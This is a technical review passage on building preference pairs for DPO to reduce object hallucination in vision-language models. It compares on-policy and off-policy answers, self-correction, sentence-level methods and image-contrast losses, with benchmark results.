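DPO can train on any fixed set of answer pairs. The loss is the same whether an answer comes from a person, a stronger model or the LVLM itself, but the source greatly affects the results. An answer is on-policy if the model being trained produced it, and off-policy if another model or a person did. Most methods from 2023 and 2024 use at least one off-policy answer in every pair. Most newer methods have the LVLM generate both answers, which cut the hallucination rate by a further 40% or more in the few controlled comparisons.

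### Ranking, rewriting and injecting errors

Silkie (2023) was trained on answers ranked by a stronger model. Several LVLMs of differing ability answer the same question about an image, GPT-4V rates the answers, and a higher-rated answer is paired with a lower-rated one. The resulting dataset, VLFeedback, has about 80,000 entries. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on it with DPO produced Silkie. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, this training lowered the model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 36% to 25.3%. On AMBER, the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell only from 31% to 29%.

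A rating shows only that one answer is better than another, and both may contain hallucinations. The ratings can also be wrong, because GPT-4V, the judge, often hallucinated itself. Answers from different models also differ in length, layout and vocabulary. Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback with plain DPO. The Object HalBench rate fell from 54.7% to 49.0%, but the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 57% to 65%, or about eight more questions.

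HA-DPO, also from 2023, has GPT-4 find and correct the hallucinations in the LVLM's own answer. The corrected version becomes the chosen answer and the original becomes the rejected one. In RLHF-V, people make the corrections. Because GPT-4's corrections tend to be in its own style, HA-DPO rewrites the answers in a consistent style, so that the main difference within a pair is the facts. The drawback is that the rewritten text is not quite what the LVLM would have written. The training set is small, with about 6,000 pairs.

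POVID (2024) instead starts with a correct answer from an existing dataset and uses GPT-4V to add plausible mistakes, such as a fork beside the bowl of broccoli. The original becomes the chosen answer and the altered version the rejected one, so no judge has to decide which is better. POVID also gives the LVLM a noisy copy of the image to provoke further mistakes, and uses these as rejected text. It has about 17,000 pairs. The added errors are GPT-4V's predictions of what an LVLM might get wrong, and training against them does little to suppress the hallucinations that the LVLM being trained actually produces. The noisy images partly make up for this because they draw out the LVLM's own mistakes.

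It is hard to say how well HA-DPO and POVID worked, because published results differ. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* retested the released models and found Object HalBench rates of 54.0% for HA-DPO and 50.7% for POVID, only slightly below the 55.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5-7B. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists 37.0% and 33.4%, against 52.7% for the original, a reduction of about a third in hallucinating answers. Some papers test only 50 images instead of 300, which may account for part of the difference.

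### Early methods that sample from the model

RLAIF-V (2024) has the LVLM write both answers. A stronger open model, LLaVA-NeXT, judges each claim separately, and the answer with fewer false claims becomes the chosen one. Checking a single claim, such as whether there is a fork on the table, is easier than grading a whole paragraph, so the judge need not be as capable as GPT-4V. Training on 16,000 pairs reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench rate from 55.7% to 16.0% in the same retest in which HA-DPO and POVID had almost no effect. The AMBER rate fell from 34.7% to 16.2%, while coverage fell only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.4%.

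RLAIF-V cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. If every sampled answer calls a red cup blue, no pair favours the correct colour. The chosen answer may also contain false claims, which training then reinforces. For these reasons, the method needs a lot of data and several rounds of sampling and training. It also doesn't help on every test. Peng and colleagues report that accuracy on single HallusionBench questions fell from 46.9% to 35.4%.

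Self-rewarding methods do without a stronger judge. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) have the LVLM generate candidate answers and score them step by step. They then train the model on pairs of the best and worst candidates and repeat the cycle with the updated model. An LVLM that scores its own text is likely to give high scores to whatever its language prior makes probable, so the method, CSR, adds a score for how well the text matches the image. Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of 7.62% over existing methods across twelve benchmarks and tasks, which cover general ability as well as hallucination.

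Image-text similarity has limits as a way to rank answers. Qiu and colleagues tested how often CLIP, the image-text matching model inside LLaVA, scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. CLIP did well on captions, but LLaVA's own probabilities did better on answers to questions, which have to fit the question as well as the image. CLIP also accepts only a limited length of text, so they had to cut off the ends of long answers, where hallucinations are most common.

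Favero and colleagues construct pairs by changing how the model generates text. Their decoding method, M3ID, computes two log-probabilities for each candidate token: $l_c$ with the image and $l_u$ without it. It then picks the token with the highest adjusted score:

$$\hat l = l_c + \frac{1-\gamma_t}{\gamma_t}\,(l_c - l_u), \qquad \gamma_t = e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here *t* is the token's position in the answer. With λ = 0.02, the weight on the difference is 0.2 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. The weight grows because the image's influence on the model's predictions fades as the text gets longer. M3ID doesn't change the prediction if the most likely token has a probability above 30%, since boosting the difference everywhere would also disrupt words such as "of" that don't depend on the image.

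Suppose that at the fiftieth token the model gives "blue" a probability of 25% and "red" 20%. Without the image, those probabilities would be 30% and 5%. Ordinary decoding would favour "blue", but M3ID gives "red" a score of 0.77 and "blue" −1.70, so the model writes "red".

M3ID+DPO uses text decoded in this way as the chosen answer and text generated without the image as the rejected one. Without the image, the model would describe an entirely different scene, so the rejected answer begins with the first sentence of a description generated with the image. Favero and colleagues trained an early 7-billion-parameter LLaVA on 10,000 such pairs, without any labels. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell from 8.1% to 5.7%, and coverage rose from 53.3% to 55.8%. M3ID alone, with no training, reached 5.9% and 55.1%, so DPO improved captions only slightly. DPO helped more on POPE,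 where accuracy rose from 64.9% to 70.3% with M3ID alone and to 74.4% after training. The original model answered "yes" to 84% of the questions, and much of the gain came from correcting this bias.

Too much amplification makes the method leave out things that are both visible and predictable, such as the man holding a dog's leash. At λ = 0.1, these omissions reduced coverage to 45.5%.

### Why off-policy answers teach badly

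If an LVLM writes "a blue cup stands to the right of a bowl", GPT-4V might supply the chosen answer "a crimson mug sits just left of a ceramic serving bowl". Only the LVLM's colour and position were wrong, but DPO also raises the probability of "mug", "sits" and "ceramic". The model can therefore lower its loss by learning GPT-4V's vocabulary without getting better at colours.

Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, using 200 hallucinated descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4V corrected each description, and LLaVA separately corrected the same originals after receiving a list of its mistakes. The researchers then compared the average log-probability per token that LLaVA gives to the originals and to each set of corrections. GPT-4V's corrections were clearly less probable than the originals, while LLaVA's own were about as probable as the originals.

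Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, found a similar gap in RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs. They used a score that is negative when the untrained model favours the rejected answer. RLHF-V's pairs averaged −58.5, and 68.3% were negative. Pairs built from the model's own answers averaged +12.4 or +45.6, depending on how they were made. A model that hallucinates is expected to favour the hallucinated answer before training, so a negative score is a problem only to the extent that it reflects wording. The model also has less to learn from a pair with a high positive score, because it already ranks the two answers correctly.

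*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* also points out that the KL divergence goes to infinity if the policy gives meaningful probability to an answer that the reference model would never produce, so no amount of DPO could teach the policy that answer.

LVLMs give every text some nonzero probability, so in practice this is a matter of degree. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, under the formula for the best policy. That is enough to make some improbable answers likely, but a long answer in an unfamiliar style can be improbable by a much larger factor.

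A more practical obstacle is that DPO can almost stop learning from a pair while the model is still very unlikely to write the chosen answer. This can happen when the answer starts out very improbable, because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives a 50-token chosen answer a log-probability of −150, or about 5% for a typical token, and training raises this to −100, or about 13.5% per token. With β = 0.1, this gain of 50 gives an implicit reward of 5. If the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the weight σ(−margin) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007, so the pair has almost stopped contributing to training.

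*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from RLHF-V's) adds an argument about individual tokens. Suppose the model wrongly ranks "blue" first and "red" second, and the off-policy answer has "crimson". A training step that raises the probability of "crimson" takes probability from both other words but leaves "blue" ahead of "red", so the model continues to hallucinate unless "crimson" overtakes "blue". The proof assumes that only the model's last layer changes and considers only the chosen answer. The paper also states that the gap between "blue" and "red" never narrows. Its own update rule implies the reverse, although "blue" does stay ahead. The practical lesson is still sound. If the model itself wrote "blue" in the rejected answer, DPO lowers that word's probability directly, and "red" can take its place.

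### Moving the reference model towards the corrections

OPA-DPO (On-Policy Alignment DPO), proposed in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, keeps the expert corrections but fine-tunes the model on them before DPO. The LVLM answers 4,800 prompts, and GPT-4V marks the faulty sentences and revises them with as few changes as possible. Ordinary fine-tuning then makes the revised answers and the dataset's reference answers more probable under the model. The fine-tuned model becomes DPO's reference model. The final loss also includes an image-contrast term and an anchor term.

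In the study's tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the fine-tuning step lowered the Object HalBench rate from 23.0% to 13.0%. It also lowered the AMBER rate from 22.6% to 11.6%, with coverage almost unchanged (48.0% without the step and 47.9% with it). DPO alone hardly changed the probability the model assigned to 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily, while the full method made them much more probable.

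The extra fine-tuning step also gives the model more training on good answers, so the comparison does not isolate the on-policy effect. Fine-tuning alone lowered the AMBER rate to 23.2%, about as low as DPO alone, and combining the two lowered it much further.

### Filtering the model's own answers

Yu and colleagues sample both answers, as RLAIF-V does, but try to guarantee that the chosen one is free of hallucinations. They train a classifier that labels a whole answer as hallucinated or not. To create the training labels, they had LLaVA-1.5-7B answer about 8,400 questions, then had DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, grade the answers using a reference answer and the COCO object labels. The classifier is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B that takes both the image and the reference answer as input. Its labels matched DeepSeek-V3's on 90% of held-out cases.

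For each prompt, the LVLM writes five answers. The one with the lowest estimated probability of hallucination becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer. If all five probabilities are above 50%, or all are below it, the prompt is dropped. Keeping those prompts nearly doubled the data but raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 19.0%.

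The first round is not fully on-policy, because its chosen answers are reference answers from the datasets, used partly to teach the model to write at greater length. That round lowered the Object HalBench rate only from 55.0% to 48.7%, and a second round with sampled answers lowered it to 13.7%. When Yu and colleagues used the reference answers as the chosen ones in the second round too, and changed nothing else, the rate was 24.3%. This is the cleanest test of on-policy data so far, though it may exaggerate the benefit somewhat because the off-policy version repeats material from the first round. Off-policy answers can also teach the model a good deal, since they halved the rate that remained after the first round.

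The full method gives more weight to pairs that the model distinguishes poorly, which brought the rate to 12.3%. On MMHal-Bench, the hallucination rate fell from 61% to 30%. DeepSeek-V3 graded the training answers using that benchmark's 0-to-6 scale and hallucination cut-off, so some of this improvement may come from matching the benchmark's standard.

### Having the model correct itself

AVES-DPO, from Lim and colleagues, addresses mistakes that appear in every sample. It splits the LVLM's description into objects, attributes and relations. Two object detectors check the objects, and two large Qwen3-VL models settle cases where the detectors disagree and check the attributes and relations. An element counts as false only if two checkers agree. The LVLM then receives the list of errors and rewrites its description, first removing or replacing the false parts and then adding missing detail.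 The new version goes through the same checks, with up to three attempts for the 7-billion-parameter model. If a version passes, it becomes the chosen answer and the original description becomes the rejected one. If none passes, the procedure discards the example.

Lim and colleagues label the feedback "Self", but the model being trained supplies only the wording. The knowledge of what is wrong comes from outside, in part from models with more than four times as many parameters.

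Training on 5,200 pairs with self-corrected answers lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.4% to 12.2%. Training on the same number of GPT-4V corrections lowered it only to 38.4% and hardly changed the rate on AMBER (from 32.5% to 31.7%). Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to the mismatch in wording, but the repeated checks on the self-corrected answers may also have helped.

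Three studies have now compared the two kinds of chosen answer on the same model and benchmark:

| Object HalBench rate, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before training | Off-policy chosen answers | On-policy chosen answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (GPT-4V revisions, without and with prior fine-tuning) | 55.7% | 23.0% | 13.0% |
| Yu and colleagues (reference answers or filtered samples) | 55.0% | 24.3% | 13.7% |
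| Lim and colleagues (GPT-4V's corrections or the model's own) | 51.4% | 38.4% | 12.2% |

The on-policy side may also have benefited from extra fine-tuning in the first study, fresher material in the second and stricter checking in the third. Because these possible advantages vary across the studies, they are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

AVES-DPO's low hallucination rates came with a drop in coverage on AMBER, from 50.5% to 40.8%, despite the step that adds detail. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated also fell, from 7.1% to 3.3%, so its descriptions became more accurate as well as less complete. The method did best on relations, which most training data covers poorly. Accuracy on AMBER's relation questions rose from 58.5% to 66.6%, and from 63.0% to 77.5% for the 13-billion-parameter model, although the larger model lost general ability.

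### Stepping in at the first false sentence

Whole descriptions are awkward to use in this kind of training because one early mistake can cause others. Peng and colleagues found that removing hallucinated objects from the second sentence of a description reduced hallucination in the sentences that followed. They could get the same effect by running an object detector while the model writes, but that slows every answer, so they intervened during training instead.

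Their method, SENTINEL, builds pairs one sentence at a time:

1. The LVLM writes several candidates for the next sentence, given the image, the question and the description so far.
2. A parser extracts the objects from each candidate, and two detectors look for them in the image. An object counts as present or absent only if both detectors agree.
3. A sentence with an absent object becomes the rejected answer. A sentence whose objects are all present becomes the chosen one, preferably one that mentions something already in the description.
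4. The chosen sentence joins the description, and the process repeats.

Both sentences in a pair follow the same hallucination-free text. The model learns what to write at the point where it would first hallucinate, and the loss compares two sentences instead of two full paragraphs. The method favors sentences that refer back to earlier objects because unconnected sentences gave worse results in an experiment.

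Peng and colleagues report that SENTINEL reduced hallucination by about 92% on Object HalBench and 65% on AMBER. In a retest by Lim and colleagues, SENTINEL used roughly 8,600 training pairs and cut the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 51.4% to 12.6%. That is a reduction of about 75%, on par with AVES-DPO. Coverage fell from 50.5% to 43.7%, a smaller drop than with AVES-DPO.

The detectors check only whether objects are present. A sentence that mentions a blue cup passes if the image contains a cup of any colour, so SENTINEL cannot directly teach colours or positions. In the same retest, accuracy on AMBER's relation questions fell from 58.5% to 48.7%. The description scores on Object HalBench and AMBER measure the same thing the detectors check, so they would not show this kind of decline.

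### Pairs that target perception

Zhang and colleagues observed that an LVLM often attends to the right part of an image but still gives the wrong answer. When LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention was already concentrated on the correct region, it answered only 66.3% of questions about text in images correctly. If the model has found the evidence but fails to use it, a clearer view may be enough for it to answer correctly.

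P²-DPO generates both answers from the LVLM but varies the image. For the first kind of pair, it uses the model's attention to find the most relevant region. The model is given the picture and an enlarged crop of that region for the chosen answer, and the picture with the region partly erased for the rejected one. For the second kind, the rejected answer comes from a noisy picture and the chosen answer from the clean one, with a decoding step that, like M3ID, amplifies the difference between the good and the bad view. P²-DPO uses no judge to compare the answers, on the assumption that a better view gives a more truthful answer.

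The assumption mostly holds. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-Max, a large language model, compare the pairs with RLHF-V's human-written answers, which they had not used for training. It flagged 510 of the 5,733 pairs (9%) because it judged the chosen answer either poor or worse than the rejected one. Their automatic filter, which uses only the text's probability, removed 287 pairs, including 236 of the flagged ones. Flagged pairs still made up about 5% of the remaining 5,446.

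P²-DPO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's question-pair accuracy on HallusionBench from 13.9% to 26.4%, compared with 16.7% for DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections. The model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 36.4% to 26.7%, although another table in the paper gives 29.3% for the full method. Either figure is about twice the rate of AVES-DPO or SENTINEL. P²-DPO seems better suited to questions that require a close look at the image than to keeping descriptions free of objects that aren't there. Part of its advantage comes from an additional loss that compares the clear and erased views. Without that loss, HallusionBench accuracy was 23.6%.

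Nearly all the evidence on pair construction comes from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model. P²-DPO is one of the few methods with results on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the gains are smaller. The model's hallucination rate on AMBER fell from 29.0% to 24.9%, and its accuracy on HallusionBench rose from 31.9% to 36.7%.

### Giving harder pairs more weight

DA-DPO, from Qiu and colleagues, aims to make better use of existing large off-policy collections. It uses 180,000 pairs from an earlier method, BPO, whose rejected answers contain injected errors or come from prompts that weaken the image. Many of these pairs are easy because the rejected answer is obviously wrong. During plain DPO, the margin on easy pairs kept growing while the margin on hard pairs lagged behind.

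DA-DPO estimates the difficulty of each preference pair with two models that need no further training. It uses CLIP to measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA to measure how much more probability the model assigns to the chosen answer. It then rescales the two gaps and combines them into a factor between 1 and 2 that is higher for easier pairs. This factor multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss.

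A larger factor makes the model learn easy pairs quickly, after which they have little influence on training. At the start, a pair with a factor of 2 has twice the gradient of a pair with a factor of 1, but its loss also flattens sooner. Once the unscaled margin passes about 0.9, the easy pair has the smaller gradient, and at a margin of 2 its gradient is less than a third as large.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Before training | DPO | DA-DPO |
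|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, answers with a hallucinated object | 36.4% | 35.7% | 28.0% |
| AMBER, coverage | 51.0% | 58.4% | 57.4% |
| Object HalBench, response level | 54.7% | 43.3% | 39.7% |

Weighting clearly helps, and it also recovered some of the general ability lost with plain DPO. But after training on 180,000 pairs, DA-DPO still has an Object HalBench rate of 39.7%, three times the rate that AVES-DPO, SENTINEL and the classifier method reach with fewer than 10,000 pairs each. DA-DPO raises coverage while the other three lower it, but this gain is not dependable, because coverage fell from 74.8% to 64.1% on the newer LLaVA-OneVision-7B.

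Simply removing the easiest quarter of pairs was less effective, giving an AMBER rate of 37.8%, which is worse than plain DPO on the full set. The hardest pairs aren't always the best either. Qiu and colleagues split the data into four groups by LLaVA's estimate of difficulty and trained on each separately. The hardest group gave an Object HalBench rate of 46.7%, worse than the 42.3% from the next hardest. They suspect labelling errors are the cause, because the rejected answer is correct in some of the hardest pairs.

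## Evidence that DPO can learn preferences without using the image

Every method so far attaches an image to each preference pair and relies on the model learning which answer fits the image. But DPO's loss falls whenever the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, whatever the reason. If the two answers differ in style as well as accuracy, the model can learn to prefer the chosen answer's style and ignore the image.

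### Training with the images removed

In their MDPO paper, Wang and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Bunny model on 10,000 preference pairs from VLFeedback, once with ordinary DPO and once with the same questions and answers but no images ("DPO (No Image)"). On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images did about as well as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

Wang and colleagues call this problem "unconditional preference", meaning that the model learns to prefer certain answers regardless of the image. They also found that adding more pairs didn't improve plain DPO. After DPO, the Bunny model often accepted false premises in questions. On the twelve MMHal-Bench questions with false premises, its average score was 0.83 out of 6 before training and 1.50 after DPO. With MDPO, which adds a comparison between images, it was 4.17.

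The No Image result comes from one small model, one dataset and one benchmark of 96 questions. Ordinary DPO raised the overall score only from 2.11 to 2.28, so there was little improvement that could have depended on the images. All of it came from the 12 questions about a scene's environment, where the average rose from 2.25 to 4.25. On the other 84 questions, the average fell from 2.10 to 2.00. The same comparison would be more informative with training data that clearly reduces hallucination. This experiment shows that the small gain didn't require images, but not that DPO ignores images when it has them.

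### How wording alone can separate the answers

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference between two answers into a text part and an image part. With $v$ for the image and $q$ for the question,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid v,q)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid q)}{\pi(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid v,q)}{\pi(y_w \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid v,q)}{\pi(y_l \mid q)}}_{\text{image part}}$$

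The text part is the preference the model would have if it saw only the question, and the image part is what the image adds. DPO rewards any increase in their sum. Suppose the photograph shows a red cup, the chosen answer is "red" and the rejected answer is "blue". In the last column, a photograph of a blue cup is assumed to reverse the sign of the image part.

| Model | Text part | Image part | Preference for "red", red cup | Preference for "red", blue cup |
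|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2 | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| Learned from text | +8 | +1 | +9 | +7 |
| Learned from the image | −2 | +11 | +9 | −13 |

With β = 0.1, both trained models have a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313, but the model that learned from text would also call a blue cup red.

This shortcut would fail on a dataset with as many blue cups as red ones. The text part can lower the loss across a whole dataset only if the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones in some regular way. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence* describes one such regularity in pathology, where some diagnoses are more common than others. A model can learn to prefer the common ones without using the tissue image.

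Common preference datasets contain many regularities of this kind. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on InternVL2-8B, an open LVLM, to pick the chosen answer with and without access to the images. The table gives their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset, where guessing would score 50%.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
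|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

A reward model given no images performed almost as well as one given images. Bunny's preference pairs also came from VLFeedback, so Bunny probably had similar text clues in the No Image experiment.

Length is a weak clue to which answer was chosen. The chosen answer is longer in 59.8% of VLFeedback's pairs, 67.8% of RLHF-V's and 31.5% of POVID's, so a rule based on length alone would reach at most about 69% accuracy. The text-only models remained accurate when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths. In POVID, the errors that GPT-4V inserts often come with details the question didn't ask for, and a model can learn to reject answers with such details.

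These text shortcuts work poorly on other datasets. Reward models given images averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. On those other datasets, their accuracy was 39.5 percentage points lower for pairs that a text-only model got wrong than for pairs it got right. Li and colleagues gave more weight during training to pairs that were difficult for a text-only model, which raised accuracy on the other datasets to 78.5%. Since the training data stayed the same, this is good evidence that text shortcuts cause part of the drop in accuracy on other datasets.

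This result comes from reward models, so it may not fully apply to DPO policies, although both train on the same kind of loss. Some text clues are also legitimate, because an implausible claim is more likely to be false. The datasets are largely off-policy, and it is unclear how far the result extends to on-policy pairs, whose answers should differ less in style and so offer fewer clues.

In the P²-DPO paper, Zhang and colleagues make a related argument about pairs made by correcting or inserting errors, which they call "vision-agnostic". They argue that both answers rest on nearly the same visual evidence, so the two gradients largely cancel in the parameters that process the image. The argument is partly heuristic, and it omits a benefit of this cancellation. If the answers differ only in whether they say "red" or "blue", the remaining gradient comes mainly from the colour, which is what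 the model needs to learn.

### Changing the image after training

A more direct test is to change or remove the image after preference training and see whether the model responds. Feng and colleagues masked the key content in copies of 200 images and compared the vectors LLaVA computed at the last token for the originals and the copies. The two sets of vectors largely overlapped both before and after DPO training, so DPO had apparently not made the model much more sensitive to missing content. This is weak evidence, though, because masking could move each image's vector a long way while the two sets still covered the same region.

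*Contamination, Prior, or Evidence* measures how much a model's answers change when the image changes. It asks the same question about two slides from different patients with the same type of cancer but opposite findings. The sensitivity score is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of answer probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. The score was 0.072 before preference training and 0.067 after training on contrasts between a slide and a damaged copy. Training on pairs of real slides with opposite findings raised it to 0.190. The study didn't test plain DPO, but it shows that preference training doesn't automatically make a model use the image more.

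DPO can even make a model rely less on the image. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) gave a model conflicting evidence, some as an image and some as text. Before training, the model mostly followed whichever came last. After DPO on 1,834 pairs, it relied slightly less on the image when the image came last and more on the text when the text came last.

*BTS* (Shin, 2026) tested one remedy, which is to use the model's own image-free answers as the rejected ones. LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained on 2,347 pairs, with the chosen answers taken from a question-answering dataset. POPE accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.5% with random sampling and from 86.3% to 84.9% with popular sampling. The small drop with adversarial sampling could be due to chance. A variant with slightly different token weights did not significantly change CHAIR scores.

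Most of the new POPE errors were "no" answers about objects that were present. With random sampling, these rose from 251 to 293 out of 2,400 questions. Training on similar pairs had raised POPE accuracy for Favero and colleagues, but their model initially answered "yes" far too often, whereas Shin's already leaned towards "no". A general shift towards "no" would explain both results, even if neither model had learned to use the image better.

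### Contextual Preference Gain

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a measure of how much extra information strengthens a model's preference. Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is the DPO margin with the full input $x$ minus the margin with a reduced input $x'$:

$$\text{CPG}(x,x') = \big[\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big] - \big[\hat r(x',y_w) - \hat r(x',y_l)\big]$$

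Each bracket compares two answers to the same input, so the partition functions still cancel. If the margin is 1.5 with the full input and 1.1 with the reduced input, CPG is 1.5 − 1.1 = 0.4.

Ko and colleagues use SENTINEL's pairs, which come with a hallucination-free caption of the image. The full input consists of the image, the question and this caption, and the reduced input omits only the caption. CPG in this form therefore measures the use of the caption and is at best indirect evidence about the use of the image.

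Across several models, higher CPG was associated with lower hallucination rates on both Object HalBench and AMBER. Ko and colleagues then trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open LVLM, with DPO and two variants, SimPO (which drops the reference model) and RDPO (which corrects for answer length). On 2,000 training examples, CPG values clustered near zero for all three methods. They conclude that these methods are "context-blind".

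That conclusion is too strong, because CPG measures change relative to the reference model. Suppose the reference model favours the chosen answer by 6 units of log-probability with the caption and by 2 without it, and DPO raises these to 16 and 12. Both margins are 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so CPG is zero. But the caption still strengthens the model's preference by 4 units, as it did before training. A CPG near zero therefore means training didn't increase the caption's influence, and the model may have used captions well all along.

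Another of their experiments counts against the idea that DPO ignores the image completely. When they randomly masked captions during training, with a probability of 50%, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench after DPO rose from 2.5% to 13.0%. Masking captions shouldn't matter if DPO ignored them.

### Training the model to increase the gain

Ko and colleagues' own method, C²-DPO, adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

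$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2\text{-DPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x) + \lambda_c\big[-\log\sigma(\text{CPG}(x,x'))\big] + \lambda_u\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x')$$

The middle (calibration) term rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. The model could satisfy this term by reducing its margin when the caption is absent, so the last term trains it to prefer the chosen answer in that case too. The weights λ_c and λ_u are between 0.3 and 0.5.

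The table gives the response-level rate on Object HalBench and the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucinated object.

| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5-7B, AMBER | Qwen2-VL-2B, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL-2B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with captions | 5.9% | 14.9% | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Adding DPO without captions | 7.1% | 15.9% | 3.3% | 22.5% |
| Adding the calibration term | 5.9% | 15.0% | 3.5% | 18.6% |
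| All three terms (C²-DPO) | 4.8% | 13.8% | 1.6% | 16.1% |

C²-DPO has the lowest rate in every column, although LLaVA's accuracy on HallusionBench fell from 47.5% to 47.0%. The gains on Object HalBench are small, at about three answers per model if the test used the usual 300 images. The choice of weights affects the rate about as much. For LLaVA, changing λ_c from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rate from 4.8% to 7.4%, which is worse than DPO with captions. Ko and colleagues also chose the weights using Object HalBench, which probably inflates the results there.

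The calibration term is meant to raise CPG, but adding it alone didn't improve LLaVA and made Qwen2-VL-2B worse. This weakens the case that the correlation between CPG and hallucination is causal, because if a higher CPG were enough to reduce hallucination, the calibration term should have helped by itself. However, Ko and colleagues don't report CPG for that run, so the term may not have raised it as intended. The calibration term does help when the model also trains without captions, lowering LLaVA's hallucination rate from 7.1% to 4.8%. CPG may matter only when the preference without the caption stays correct, or CPG and hallucination may both reflect how well a model has learned the task.

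Ko and colleagues also tried removing the image instead of the caption when training Qwen2-VL-2B. The Object HalBench rate was again 1.6%, but the AMBER rate was 18.2%, slightly worse than the 17.5% from DPO with captions. Adding noise to the image gave similar rates (1.7% and 18.1%). They suggest that removing the image makes for a poor comparison because it takes away the evidence both answers depend on. Their method also raised a text-only model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, from 27.4% to 29.7%, so at least some of its benefit has nothing to do with images.

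## Training on contrasts between images

A model can often tell the chosen answer from the rejected one by its wording, as the experiment with the images removed suggested. One remedy is to keep the answer the same and change the image. A general preference for certain words then no longer helps, so the model has to respond to a difference between the images to lower the loss.

### One answer, two images

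MDPO, from Wang and colleagues, adds a loss of this kind to ordinary DPO. Let $m$ be the image, $x$ the question on its own, and $m'$ a rejected image, which fits the chosen answer less well:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(m,x,y_w) - \hat r(m',x,y_w)\big)$$

Both terms are implicit rewards of the same chosen answer, one computed with each image. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of "A red cup stands to the left of a bowl" by 6 with both images, both implicit rewards rise by 0.6 and the loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. If the log-probability instead rises by 6 with the original photograph and not at all with the rejected one, the margin is 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.437. The full MDPO loss is the sum of the DPO loss, this image loss and the anchor loss.

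The rejected image is a random crop of the original. Wang and colleagues give a figure of less than 20% of the original, but they don't say clearly whether the crop keeps or removes that share. Keeping it fits better with their description of the crops as lacking visual information, because removing a strip from the edge would often leave the cup and the bowl in full view.

The 3-billion-parameter Bunny model had a response-level hallucination rate of 27.0% on Object HalBench when trained with the default crop as the rejected image. The rate was 33.7% with crops of 20–50%, 32.3% with a standard set of image distortions and 40.7% with an unrelated photograph. An unrelated photograph is probably too easy to reject, because almost nothing in the answer matches it.

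The main results compare DPO and MDPO on the same 10,000 pairs:

| Model and training | Object HalBench, response level | AMBER, answers with a hallucinated object | AMBER, coverage | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, before training | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% | 58% |
| Bunny-3B, DPO | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% | 56% |
| Bunny-3B, MDPO | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% | 42% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, before training | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% | 57% |
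| LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 65% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, MDPO | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% | 54% |

Wang and colleagues call the fall in Bunny's coverage minor, but 8.2 points is more than a tenth of its original coverage. Some of the reduction in hallucination probably comes from saying less. The objects Bunny still mentioned were more reliable, with the hallucinated share halving from 9.8% to 4.9%, but this could also partly reflect shorter descriptions, because hallucinations cluster towards the end. LLaVA's improvement is harder to explain this way, because its coverage barely changed while the share of descriptions with a hallucinated object fell by ten points.

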